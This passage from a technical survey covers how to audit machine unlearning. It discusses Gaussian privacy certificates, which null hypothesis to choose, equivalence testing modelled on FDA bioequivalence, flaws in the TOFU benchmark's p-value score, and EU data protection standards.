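For μ = 1, choosing δ = 10⁻⁵ gives ε of about 4.4. From those two numbers alone, an auditor would conclude that a test at the 5% level might have 99% power, when the true limit is 26%. The same algorithm also satisfies the definition with ε = 1 and δ = 0.127, which gives a limit of 26.3%, although a δ that large would look alarming on its own. An auditor should therefore ask for the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs before dismissing a certificate because of its large ε.

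### Why the Gaussian version suits large models

Providers obtain certificates by adding noise, and the amount they need depends heavily on the kind of guarantee. Pandey and colleagues argue that the Gaussian guarantee is the natural one for models with about as many weights as training records.

Let r be the largest error the noise must hide, and p the number of weights. To reach δ = 0, the provider can use noise whose probability density falls exponentially with its length, as Guo and colleagues do. This noise has average length p·r/ε. A Gaussian guarantee needs normal noise with standard deviation r/μ in each weight, which has length about √p·r/μ. For 10,000 weights, r = 1 and ε = μ = 1, the average length is 10,000 for the exponential noise and about 100 for the normal noise.

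Two further results of Dong and colleagues support the choice. Many other kinds of noise behave increasingly like Gaussian noise as the number of weights grows. When the noise is Gaussian, the Gaussian curve describes its effect exactly, which no single pair of ε and δ can do.

Zou and colleagues, using a guarantee with δ = 0, had concluded that accurately unlearning even one record takes at least two Newton steps in this setting. Pandey and colleagues prove that one noisy step is enough under the Gaussian guarantee. They also simulated logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with between 500 and 5,000 weights and an equal number of records. The gap in test loss between unlearned and retrained models shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the number of weights, when they used Gaussian noise, but did not shrink with the older kind of noise.

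The comparison slightly favors the Gaussian method. Pandey and colleagues, who write ε for the quantity called μ here, set both parameters to 0.75, but equal values do not give equal protection. At the 5% level, the Gaussian guarantee then allows a power of 18.5% and the older one 10.6%. This difference is the same for every model size, so it cannot explain an advantage that grows with the number of weights. In the slides for their ICLR 2026 talk, Pandey and colleagues report a similar pattern on real data. The two guarantees performed about equally for a model with 784 weights on handwritten digits, while the Gaussian one did better for a model with 3,161 weights on film reviews.

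### Repeated deletions

Deletion requests keep arriving after a provider releases its first unlearned model. In Guo and colleagues' method, the limit on the leftover error grows in proportion to the number of removals, but the provider draws the noise that hides this error only once, during training. After ten removals, both the limit and ε are ten times as large as after one, so the provider eventually has to retrain.

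An auditor or attacker can also keep every released version of a model. If a provider hid the errors in two successive models under the same noise, each model could be well protected on its own, but subtracting one from the other would cancel the noise and expose the change in the error. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) therefore certifies the whole sequence of released models by comparing it with the sequence that exact retraining would have produced under the same noise and the same rule for choosing deletions. That rule may depend on earlier releases, so the certificate covers someone who studies one model before deciding what to have deleted next.

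Gaussian guarantees combine neatly over such a sequence. If the guarantee for release t, given everything released before it, has parameter μ_t, the sequence has parameter μ whenever

μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_T² ≤ μ²

Ten releases with μ_t = 0.5 thus give a total of 1.58, and an auditor's maximum power at the 5% level rises from 13% for one release to 47% for all ten. The simplest rule for (ε,δ) guarantees adds the values instead, so ten releases with ε = 0.5 would have a combined ε of 5, which permits almost perfect detection.

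To keep the total at μ = 1 over ten equal releases, each release must have a μ_t of about 0.32. If the errors are equally large, each release needs ten times the noise variance that a single release at μ = 1 would need. The extra noise is necessary because an observer can average the models, which tends to cancel the fresh noise in each release but not errors that are similar across releases.

Kuang and Xia reduce the noise needed by letting it accumulate across releases. Each release keeps the previous noise and adds a little more, so it exposes only the change in the error since the last release, which is usually much smaller than the error itself. With a limit of M deletions, they show that, in the worst case, independent noise needs about M times the variance of accumulated noise. Accumulated noise needs about as much variance as a single release after all M deletions. If a request would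 exceed the limit, the provider retrains exactly. In simulations and on credit-default data, accumulated noise also gave more accurate models for the same guarantee. The theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as the data grow, so it does not cover the large models that Pandey and colleagues had in mind.

### Unlearning a whole distribution

Some requests concern a kind of data, such as toxic language, more than particular records. Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, use trade-off functions to describe what remains after someone edits a dataset to remove such material. They compare the distribution p of the edited data with an unwanted distribution and a retained one, and set two conditions:

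T(p, unwanted) ≤ f_d (removal)

T(p, retained) ≥ f_c (preservation)

Preservation works like a certificate, since the edited data must be hard to tell from the data worth keeping. Removal reverses the inequality, so a test must be able to tell the edited data from the unwanted data at least as easily as a chosen benchmark requires. High power therefore indicates success for removal, though it would indicate failure for certified unlearning.

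With bell-curve benchmarks, the provider might require the edited data to be at least as far from the unwanted data as two curves 3 units apart, and at least as close to the retained data as two curves 0.5 units apart. Some combinations of requirements are impossible to meet, because when the unwanted and retained data resemble each other, moving away from one means moving away from the other. Pandey and Kulkarni work out the achievable combinations for several families of distributions. They also find that neither of two practical ways of choosing what to delete, random removal and selective removal, achieves every combination that is theoretically possible.

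The framework helps to decide which records should go into the forget set, but it does not certify the model. Training, like any processing of data, cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The preservation guarantee therefore carries over to a model trained on the edited data, but the removal guarantee may not, because two clearly different datasets can produce similar models.

### Why one model cannot confirm the guarantee

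A certificate's guarantee depends on the assumptions in its proof. Guo and colleagues assume a linear model with a convex loss and a regularisation term, so retraining has only one possible endpoint and they can bound the Newton step's distance from it. Pandey and colleagues relax some conditions for large models but still need convexity, smoothness and assumptions about how the data arise. They also need the number of deletions to grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of records, which is about 32 for a million records. A neural network's error surface usually has many valleys, so these proofs do not apply.

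Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss. Their method first shrinks the original weight vector, if necessary, until its length is at most C₀. Any two possible starting points are then at most 2C₀ apart, however much the forget set influenced training. The provider then trains on the retain set for T steps, limiting the size of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise at each step. The noise makes it harder to tell from the final weights which starting point was used.

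This generality requires a lot of noise. With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the best step size, Koloskova and colleagues' basic formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 20·C₀/√T per weight in each step. For a million weights and 10,000 steps, the noise vector in a single step would be about 200 times as long as the vector of starting weights. In practice they use a tighter calculation, and a variant of their method pulls the weights towards zero to keep them from growing. They report better results than existing methods in their experiments, but judging by the formula, a strong certificate for a very large network would be hard to obtain.

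Even where the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the algorithm, not any single model. A provider could run the certified code with the noise switched off. It could also draw the noise twenty times and release the most accurate result, but that would be a different algorithm, without the proven guarantee. In both cases the released weights might look ordinary. The auditor therefore has to check the source of the random numbers as well as the proof and the code.

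A disagreement between the released model and one retrained model does not show that the certificate is false either. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, made tiny changes to CIFAR10 forget-set images. For more than 7% of the images, they found an altered version that an unlearned model still classified correctly but a retrained one did not. They also prove that certified models can disagree with retrained ones in this way. But two independent retraining runs can also disagree about slightly altered images, even though they satisfy the definition with ε = δ = 0.

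## Which hypothesis should be the null

The null hypothesis is what the auditor presumes before looking at any evidence. If the null is "forgotten", the model passes unless there is strong evidence against it, and the level α limits only the rate of false accusations. If the null is "not forgotten", the provider must supply strong evidence of forgetting for the model to pass, and α limits only the rate of false certifications. In each case, the rate of the other error depends on the test's power.

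### The same answers under each null

Planted marks show how much the choice of null can matter. Suppose a model trained without a user's mark gives the chosen label 10% of the time, and the auditor treats a rate of 15% or more as "not forgotten". The auditor sends 30 independent queries and tests at the 5% level.

If the null is "forgotten", the auditor accuses the provider at seven or more hits. A model with a hit rate of 10% produces seven or more hits 2.6% of the time and six or more 7.3% of the time, so a lower cut-off would exceed the test's significance level. If the null is "not forgotten", the auditor certifies the model only at zero or one hit. A model with a hit rate of 15% produces that result 4.8% of the time.

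| Null | The model passes with | A model at 10% fails | A model at 15% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Six hits or fewer | 2.6% | 85% |
| Not forgotten | Zero or one hit | 82% | 4.8% |

A model with four hits passes the first test and fails the second. Thirty queries are too few to reliably tell a 10% hit rate from 15%, so the choice of null determines which side bears more of the risk of error. This choice matters less with more queries. With 500 queries and a threshold of 62 hits for an accusation, both error rates would be below 5% whichever hypothesis was the null.

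An auditor can also run both tests, certifying a model at zero or one hit, accusing it at seven or more, and calling the result inconclusive in between. With 30 queries, the result would be inconclusive for about 79% of models with a true hit rate of 10% and 80% of those with a rate of 15%, which reflects how little evidence 30 queries provide.

The "not forgotten" null needs an allowed difference, such as the 15% here. If the null were that the model differs from the reference at all, no amount of data could reject it, because the true difference might always be too small to detect. The allowed difference is called an equivalence margin, and tests that use one are called equivalence tests. The "forgotten" null doesn't need a margin, which may be why researchers use it more often.

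### Which null researchers use

Sommer and colleagues presume that the provider deleted the data, and Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, make a similar presumption about an unlearning algorithm. They compare a sample of unlearned models with a sample of retrained ones. If U and R are the two distributions, the null is that

max over S of [U(S) − e^ε · R(S)] = 0

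and that the same holds with U and R swapped. The left-hand side is the smallest δ that satisfies the first line of the definition of certified unlearning. The null is therefore that the algorithm meets the definition at the chosen ε with δ = 0, for this dataset and forget set. A second test in the paper also uses the original models, from before unlearning. It presumes that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained ones as to the originals.

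Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the true ε is at most some value. Rejecting it at the 5% level gives the auditor 95% confidence that ε exceeds that value, so α limits the chance of overstating how much an algorithm leaks.

In the NeurIPS competition, Triantafillou and colleagues used the null that a model was trained on all the data and then put through unlearning. This null describes a procedure rather than a failure to forget, so it isn't the reverse of Athena's, although it looks similar to that. If the unlearning is perfect, the null is true and the data is also forgotten.

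The choice had no effect on the competition's scores either. Triantafillou and colleagues estimated both error rates for many cut-offs and combined them as

ε estimate = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Swapping the two hypotheses swaps the two rates, and the maximum stays the same.

| Work | Null hypothesis | What α limits |
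|---|---|---|
| Sommer and colleagues (Athena) | The provider deleted the data | False accusation |
| Ribero and colleagues, two samples | Unlearned and retrained models are within ε of each other | False accusation |
| Ribero and colleagues, three samples | Unlearned models are at least as close to retrained models as to the originals | False accusation |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | The true ε is at most a stated value | False accusation, by overstating ε |
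| Wang and colleagues (EVE) | The provider has not unlearned the data | False certification |
| Triantafillou and colleagues (competition) | The model trained on everything, then went through unlearning | Mistaking an unlearned model for a retrained one |

### What a high p-value means

Failing to reject the null does not show that it is true, as with the 14 wins in 20 coin tosses. A widely used language model benchmark has made this easy to overlook.

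For that benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned a language model on all of the answers and then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Their retrained reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate

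truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

after adjusting each probability for the length of the answer. A low ratio means that the model still favours the correct answer.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the reference model. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 60% of one model's ratios and 40% of the other's lie below some value, the gap at that value is 0.2. The null hypothesis is that both sets of ratios come from the same distribution.

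Maini and colleagues use the p-value as a score, called "forget quality", and treat a high value as strong forgetting. Their appendix describes it as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, but a p-value cannot measure that because its calculation assumes they are the same. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) state in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a p-value above 0.05 indicates successful unlearning.

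The trouble with this rule is clear from the test's own formula. With n questions for one model and m for the other, the auditor rejects the null when

D > √(−½ · ln(α/2)) · √((n + m)/(nm))

At α = 0.05 the first factor is 1.358. Both models answer n questions, so the second factor is √(2/n), and the required gap shrinks as the forget set grows.

| Authors to forget | Questions per model | Gap needed to reject at 5% | p-value for a gap of 0.2 |
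|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.304 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.136 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.096 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

A gap of 0.2 counts as successful unlearning with 40 questions and as a clear failure with 400. A provider could therefore improve its chance of passing by having the auditor ask fewer questions.

This seems to happen in practice. Solving the formula for the gap gives D = √(ln(2/p)/n), so we can estimate gaps from the p-values that Mekala and colleagues report. The table shows these estimates for gradient ascent, which trains in reverse on the forget set, and for a model that has not unlearned anything. The estimates are rough because the p-values are averages over three random seeds.

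| Authors to forget | Gradient ascent: p-value | Implied gap | No unlearning: p-value | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.18 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.43 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.20 | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.34 |

Gradient ascent passes only on the smallest forget set, where its implied gap is largest. For the model without unlearning, the p-value falls by 16 orders of magnitude as the forget set grows, even though the gap shrinks by almost a third. Differences in these p-values across forget sets therefore mostly reflect the number of questions in each set.

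*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) still reports the p-value as forget quality, averaged over five trials. Four of the ten existing methods in its comparison scored above 0.05 when forgetting 10 authors and below 0.05 when forgetting 20. Forgetting more authors may be harder, but doubling the number of questions could have lowered the p-values by itself.

Block and colleagues also prioritized forget quality when they chose each method's settings. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but a provider facing an audit could do the same by trying many settings and submitting the model with the highest p-value. The level α would not protect against this, because it limits only the probability of a false accusation.

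A model that is no longer useful can also pass. In the 10-author experiment by Block and colleagues, the RMU method had a forget quality of 0.53, although it scored zero for general usefulness. Maini and colleagues had warned that a model that produces gibberish may give correct and incorrect answers similarly low probabilities, so that its truth ratios resemble those of the reference. They rely on a separate usefulness score to catch such models.

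The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes that the two sets of ratios are independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. A question that produces an unusually high ratio for one model will probably do so for the other, which keeps the curves close together and raises the p-value. Maini and colleagues compared three reference models with one another and got six p-values, all above 0.76. With independent samples from one distribution, p-values would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. Six comparisons among three models are limited evidence, but if the pattern is general, the test produces fewer false accusations than α allows and more false certifications than it should.

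In *CLEAR*, which extends TOFU to images, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in the p-value as a measure of similarity. They trained ten models on growing shares of the data, from 10% to 100%, and compared each model's truth ratios with those of the model trained on all the data. A good measure of similarity should rise steadily with the share, but the p-value was the same at 10% and 20%, and the values at 60% and 80% were out of order.

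Sample size cannot explain this if every model answered the same questions, because the p-value then always falls as D rises. The more likely cause is D itself, which depends only on the widest gap between the curves. Two distances that use the whole distribution behaved as expected, and Dontsov and colleagues switched to one of them, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

A distance avoids the problem of sample size, but it has no error rate and no natural pass mark, so someone still has to choose a threshold. On the new score, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference, the model before unlearning got 0.85, and none of the 11 unlearning methods did better.

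The type of test matters as well as the number of questions. Ribero and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR10 and used four simple methods to make it forget ten images. At ε = 0, three of their tests rejected the null every time for all four methods. A fourth test, called KALE, rejected it 20% of the time for one method and never for the other three. An auditor who used only KALE would have passed three methods that every other test rejected. (The rejections do not prove that traces of the ten images remained, because the same three tests also rejected models retrained with a different batch size.)

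Audits of ε have the same limitation. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues with guarantees as loose as ε = 100,000, which rules out practically nothing, and the lower bound on ε was still about zero. Either the method unlearns far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit failed to detect the remaining influence of the deleted data. No algorithm could fail another of their audits, which used only ten runs, because the confidence intervals were so wide that the lower bound would be zero even if the auditor never guessed wrong.

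### Who should have to supply the evidence

The main argument for presuming that the data is forgotten is that a wrongful accusation could make an honest provider lose customers, pay a fine or retrain an expensive model. The risk of a wrongful accusation grows when many people run their own tests. If 10,000 users independently test an honest provider at the 5% level, about 500 of them will accuse it. At the 0.1% level that Sommer and colleagues use, about 10 will.

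Proving that a model has forgotten something can also take a lot of compute. To show that the model is close to a retrained reference, the provider may have to train that reference, which approximate unlearning is meant to avoid. If the null is "forgotten", an auditor doesn't need a retrained model and can look for a specific sign of failure, such as a planted mark that the model still responds to.

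The provider controls most of the evidence, because it has the weights and the training records and decides how much access to give. If the null is "forgotten", the provider benefits from every restriction that weakens the test, such as a limit on queries or a refusal to share the weights. If the null is "not forgotten", the same restrictions make a certificate harder to obtain, so an honest provider has a reason to cooperate.

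The two mistakes also differ in how likely anyone is to correct them. A wrongly accused provider knows about the accusation and can respond by offering more access, but someone whose data is still in a certified model will probably never find out.

The GDPR gives some support to this side. Article 5(1) sets out principles for handling personal data, including that organisations should not keep it in identifiable form for longer than necessary. Article 5(2) makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, responsible for following these principles and requires it to "be able to demonstrate compliance with" them. The right to erasure appears separately, in Article 17, but Article 24 extends the duty to demonstrate compliance to the whole regulation. A provider would demonstrate very little if its only evidence of erasure was that no auditor had found a failure.

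The legal argument has limits. These articles do not mention statistical tests or set a significance level or a margin. Even when there is a duty to have evidence, a lack of it does not prove that the data is still there. It is also open to debate whether the right to erasure covers trained models at all.

Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025) argue in *DP2Unlearning* that approximate methods fall short of the right to be forgotten because they rely on empirical evidence and have no formal guarantee. If that were correct, no statistical audit of such a method could be enough, whichever null it used. The articles above are less strict, since they require the controller to demonstrate compliance but do not specify how. Al Mahmud and colleagues do accept that forgetting need not be total. They point out that the GDPR stops applying to personal data once it has been anonymised, which leaves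 room for a tolerance.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the null depends on the decision that follows. A provider that wants a certificate is asking others to rely on its claim, so the auditor should presume "not forgotten" and the provider should have to show otherwise. A regulator that wants to impose a penalty should presume "forgotten" and prove otherwise. The two tests can have different significance levels, depending on their error costs. If neither test rejects its null, the provider would get neither a certificate nor a penalty, and could resolve this by allowing more queries or giving the auditor better access.

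## Testing for equivalence, and how large a difference to allow

With an equivalence margin, the "not forgotten" null can be written out exactly. Let d be the true difference between the unlearned model and the retrained reference on some score, and let m be the margin. The hypotheses are

null: d ≤ −m or d ≥ m

alternative: −m < d < m

With planted marks, the margin only needed an upper limit, because a hit rate below chance was no cause for concern. Comparisons with a retrained model usually need both an upper and a lower limit. If a model gets the forget set wrong far more often than a retrained one would, its errors reveal which data the provider removed.

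### Two one-sided tests

The standard procedure comes from Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who described it in 1987. It tests the two halves of the null separately. Let D be the observed difference and SE its standard error, the typical size of the random error in D. The model passes if both of these hold:

(D + m)/SE > 1.645, which rejects d ≤ −m

(m − D)/SE > 1.645, which rejects d ≥ m

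The value 1.645 again corresponds to a 5% tail, and small samples need a somewhat larger value. Running two tests does not double the error rate, because the true difference cannot be both below −m and above m, so at most one test can wrongly reject.

Rearranging the conditions gives a simpler rule: the model passes if the whole interval D ± 1.645 · SE lies between −m and m. This is a 90% confidence interval because it leaves out 5% at each end. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* sets out the same rule.

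Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the unlearned model scores 2 points above the reference.

| Standard error | 90% interval | p-value, test for any difference | p-value, test for equivalence | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.32 | 0.067 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 1 point | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.001 | A difference, and equivalence |

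In the first row, the data are consistent with a true gap of zero but also with one slightly over 5 points, so the auditor cannot certify the model. Someone who treated a non-significant difference as proof of forgetting would have passed it. In the second row, the models almost certainly differ, but by less than the margin.

Noisy data no longer help the provider. If the standard error is above about 3 points, the 90% interval is wider than the 10 points between the two limits, so no result can pass. A model with no true difference passes 61% of the time when the standard error is 2 points and over 99.9% of the time when it is 1 point.

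Asking the same models more questions reduces the standard error only up to a point, because retrained models also differ from one another. If their scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, averaging three retrained models gives a standard error of about 2 points, and reducing it to 1 takes about twelve models. With three models, the auditor would also have to estimate the standard deviation from their scores, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.92 and widens the interval to between −3.9 and 7.9.

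### The precedent in drug regulation

Makers of generic drugs must similarly show that their product works like the original. According to *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products*, 18 to 60 healthy volunteers take both drugs in a typical study. Half take the generic first and half the original, and researchers measure how much of the active substance reaches the blood over time.

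The FDA has recommended the two one-sided tests since 1992. In its *Guidance for Industry*, it asks for a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages, and this interval usually has to lie between 80% and 125%. These limits are symmetrical for a ratio because 0.8 is 1/1.25.

The null hypothesis is that the drugs differ too much, so the significance level limits the risk to patients. A generic whose true average ratio is outside the allowed range has at most a 5% chance of passing. The manufacturer bears the risk that a good drug fails, and can reduce it by recruiting more volunteers.

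In guidance reprinted in *General Guidances*, the FDA's Division of Bioequivalence describes both the equivalence margin and the significance level as its own judgments. No regulator has yet chosen either for unlearning.

### Two uses in unlearning research

Two studies from the summer of 2026 applied the procedure to unlearned models. Both show that the result depends heavily on what the auditor compares, though neither was designed to certify forgetting for a regulator.

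Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested whether the choice of weights matters in SalUn, a method that changes only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They made image classifiers forget one class at a time by changing the weights SalUn selects, an equal number of randomly chosen weights, or all the weights. They repeated this for ten classes and three random seeds on each dataset.

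After unlearning, none of the CIFAR-10 models gave the forgotten label. Habbati and colleagues then averaged each model's internal features for five images from the forgotten class and counted how many other images of that class lay closest to this average.

| Model | Images recovered, CIFAR-10 | Images recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's choice of weights | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random choice of weights | 93.9% | 26.7% |
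| All weights | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent to one another within 5 points, with p-values below 0.001, but they were about 52 points away from the retrained model. The three methods had therefore failed to the same degree. A provider could truthfully call such a model "statistically equivalent", so an auditor would have to ask which model it was compared with.

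On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, the versions differed by only 0.7 to 1.9 points, but results varied so much between classes that the test could not show equivalence. Habbati and colleagues estimate that 80% power would take about 40 classes, which looks too low. With the spread they report, 13 points from class to class, 40 classes give 80% power for each one-sided test but only about 57% for both together. Reaching 80% for both would take about 58 classes.

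A month earlier, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) had used the procedure in a study of copyright, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small language model on about 500 passages from old Dutch literature, in English and modern Dutch translations, and then made it unlearn about 130 of them. Another language model compared the outputs with the original passages and scored the similarity of features such as plot and narrative voice from 0 to 1. They also used three standard measures of word overlap. The margin was 0.1, half the gap between adjacent grades on the scale.

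None of the 18 comparisons on the retain set (nine scores in two languages) met the criterion. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning does not return a model to its state before fine-tuning, but the baseline averages in their table are those of the *fine-tuned* model, not the original one. English plot similarity, for example, falls from 0.98 to 0.79, while the original model averaged 0.27 on scores of this kind. The table therefore tests whether unlearning left the model unchanged on the passages it was supposed to keep.

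Failing an equivalence test does not show that the difference exceeds the margin, either. Subtracting each published p-value from 1 gives the p-value for the opposite test, whose null hypothesis is that the drop is no larger than 0.1. Three of the 18 drops are significantly larger than 0.1: exact copying in both languages and one measure of word overlap in English. The other 15 comparisons are inconclusive.

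The Dutch scores for style and content resemble the first row of the worked example. They fell by 0.09 to 0.20, and a separate test found no significant change in any of them. Scharrenberg and Sun concluded from this that the model's behaviour on these passages was statistically similar to before, although their equivalence tests had failed to show that.

### Run-to-run noise and what an attacker could use

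Habbati and colleagues chose a 5-point margin in advance, both because results varied by 3 to 4 points between random seeds and because they considered a 5-point difference too small to matter to an attacker.

The random variation among retrained models is a sensible lower limit for the margin. If its standard deviation is 3.5 points, 57% of retrained models lie more than 2 points from their average. A 2-point margin would exclude all of these, however much data the auditor had, even though none was trained on the forget set. A 5-point margin would exclude 15%.

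But a difference within the noise is not necessarily harmless. A provider with erratic training would get a wider margin than one with stable training. Averages are also less noisy than single runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the average over ten classes varied by less than 1 point between seeds, so a 4-point gap between two such averages would have been clearly real despite falling well inside the margin.

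Habbati and colleagues do not calculate what an attacker could do with a 5-point gap, which depends on how the gap is distributed across people. Suppose an unlearned model reveals the phone numbers of 50 out of 1,000 people, and a retrained model reveals none. The average gap is 5 points, but for those 50 people the unlearning failed completely. An auditor concerned with privacy therefore needs a margin for the worst-affected person as well as for the average.

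Attackers can also try more than once. Suppose each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of extracting someone's phone number, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of getting the number. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate per query must be below about 1 in 100,000. An auditor could show this with 95% confidence if about 300,000 queries all failed, but would have to repeat the test for each person.

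### The legal standard

European data protection law states its standard in words, without a numerical threshold. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), addresses when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside the GDPR. The Irish data protection authority had asked the board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, whether such models are always anonymous. The board answered that authorities must decide case by case.

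A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, deliberately or not, are both "insignificant". The assessment covers all the means the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access.

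The opinion concerns anonymity rather than unlearning, and it limits what people can get out of a model rather than how far the model can be from a retrained one. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) bring the two closer together. They describe one way to tell whether a conclusion about a person depends on that person's data, which is to produce a second version without their records and see whether the same conclusion follows. If it does, it rests on what is true of people in general. Comparing a model with a retrained reference follows the same logic, but the guidelines apply it to one person at a time.

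The guidelines also describe something like a margin, since the likelihood of identification need not be zero. An attack counts as effective if it gives enough accuracy and confidence for someone to distinguish a person from others and treat that person differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, an attacker correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which inference is correct, so the attack does not count. By this standard, the extraction rate above should count only successes that the attacker can recognise.

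Attacks improve, so the EDPB recommends adding safety margins when an assessment relies on what particular parties can do today. In an audit, that would mean setting a *smaller* equivalence margin than current attacks require.

The guidelines also treat the two mistakes differently. A data holder may use a stricter test as a shortcut, ignoring differences in what various parties know and can do. Passing this test is enough to show that the data is anonymous, but outsiders cannot use a failure as definitive proof that the holder broke the law. This supports using separate tests for issuing a certificate and for imposing a penalty.

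None of this produces a figure like the FDA's 80% to 125%. The guidelines are also still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Until a regulator chooses a margin, the auditor has to propose one and defend it before seeing the results, because any model could pass if the provider could choose the margin afterwards.

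### Passing on one score and failing on another

A margin on one score does not limit differences on the others. A similar problem arises in drug regulation. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* points out that two drugs with equivalent averages can still differ in how much their effects vary.

Habbati and colleagues found a sharper case on CIFAR-100. SalUn recovered 25.5% of the forgotten images, the same as the retrained model. A linear probe, which trains a simple classifier on the model's internal features to pick out the forgotten class, showed a difference that the first score missed. It recognised 92.5% of that class's images in the SalUn model and 87.4% in the retrained one, a gap of 5.1 points.

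Another experiment suggests why the scores disagree. When Habbati and colleagues allowed changes only to the early layers of the network, the first score stayed at 59%, but the probe's score was still 92.2%. Changing the late layers moved the first score to the retrained model's level without making the class harder to detect with the probe. A provider could therefore match the retrained model on one score while erasing very little.

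The obvious remedy is to require equivalence on several scores. This doesn't raise the risk of false certification, even with each test at the 5% level, because a model outside the margin on any one score passes that test at most 5% of the time. But it does make honest providers more likely to fail. With ten independent scores and 90% power on each, a model that has forgotten the data passes all ten only 35% of the time. More data on each score would raise that figure.

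Even a long list of scores leaves some differences untested. The EDPB warns in its 2024 opinion that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A proven ε limits the difference on every possible score at once, but an auditor with one model cannot confirm that the limit holds. The auditor can, however, fix the scores and margins in advance, deposit them with a third party, and keep them from the provider until it has handed over the model, so that the provider cannot tune the model to the test.

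## When the comparison with a retrained model misleads

An equivalence test covers only the scores that the auditor picks in advance. A two-sample test checks more broadly for differences between the distribution of unlearned models and the distribution of retrained ones. Certified unlearning is a statement about those two distributions, so the test seems well suited to auditing an algorithm, but it also detects differences that have nothing to do with the forget set.

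### How a two-sample test works

Each observation in the test is a complete model. Suppose an auditor has 500 unlearned models and 500 retrained ones, and describes each by a few numbers, such as its outputs on certain images. The auditor measures the distance between the two groups, then shuffles all 1,000 models, splits them into two random groups of 500 and measures the distance again. After repeating the shuffle many times, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that both groups come from the same distribution if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. If the null is true, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so the rate of false accusation is at most 5%. This bound holds for any number of models and any measure of distance.

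The test's power depends on the choice of measure. Ribero and colleagues focus on the hockey-stick divergence, which is the largest value of U(S) − e^ε · R(S) over all sets S of models, where U(S) and R(S) are the probabilities that unlearning and retraining produce a model in S. Their null hypothesis, like certified unlearning with δ = 0, requires this divergence to be zero. The set that gives the largest value contains the models that unlearning produces at least e^ε times as often as retraining does. They estimate this ratio for each model and count how many unlearned and retrained models exceed the limit. For example, if ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If 30% of unlearned models and 20% of retrained ones have some property, the expression equals 0.30 − 1.105 × 0.20 = 0.079. If the shares are 22% and 20%, it is slightly below zero, so the gap between them is within the allowance.

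### Honest retraining that fails the test

For the CIFAR-10 experiment with ten images to forget, Ribero and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional and two dense layers. The four unlearning methods were:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on the retain set.
- Pruning removes the neurons that are most active on the forget set.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) weakens the weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set.
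- Random labelling trains the model on the forget set with random labels, then on the retain set.

They also retrained models from scratch on the retain set with either half the training steps or batches of 256 images instead of 128. None of these models saw the ten images. The table shows how often each test rejected its null in ten repetitions, with 500 models per group each time. The last column is for a test of relative distance, which also uses the original models.

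| Procedure | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pruning | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
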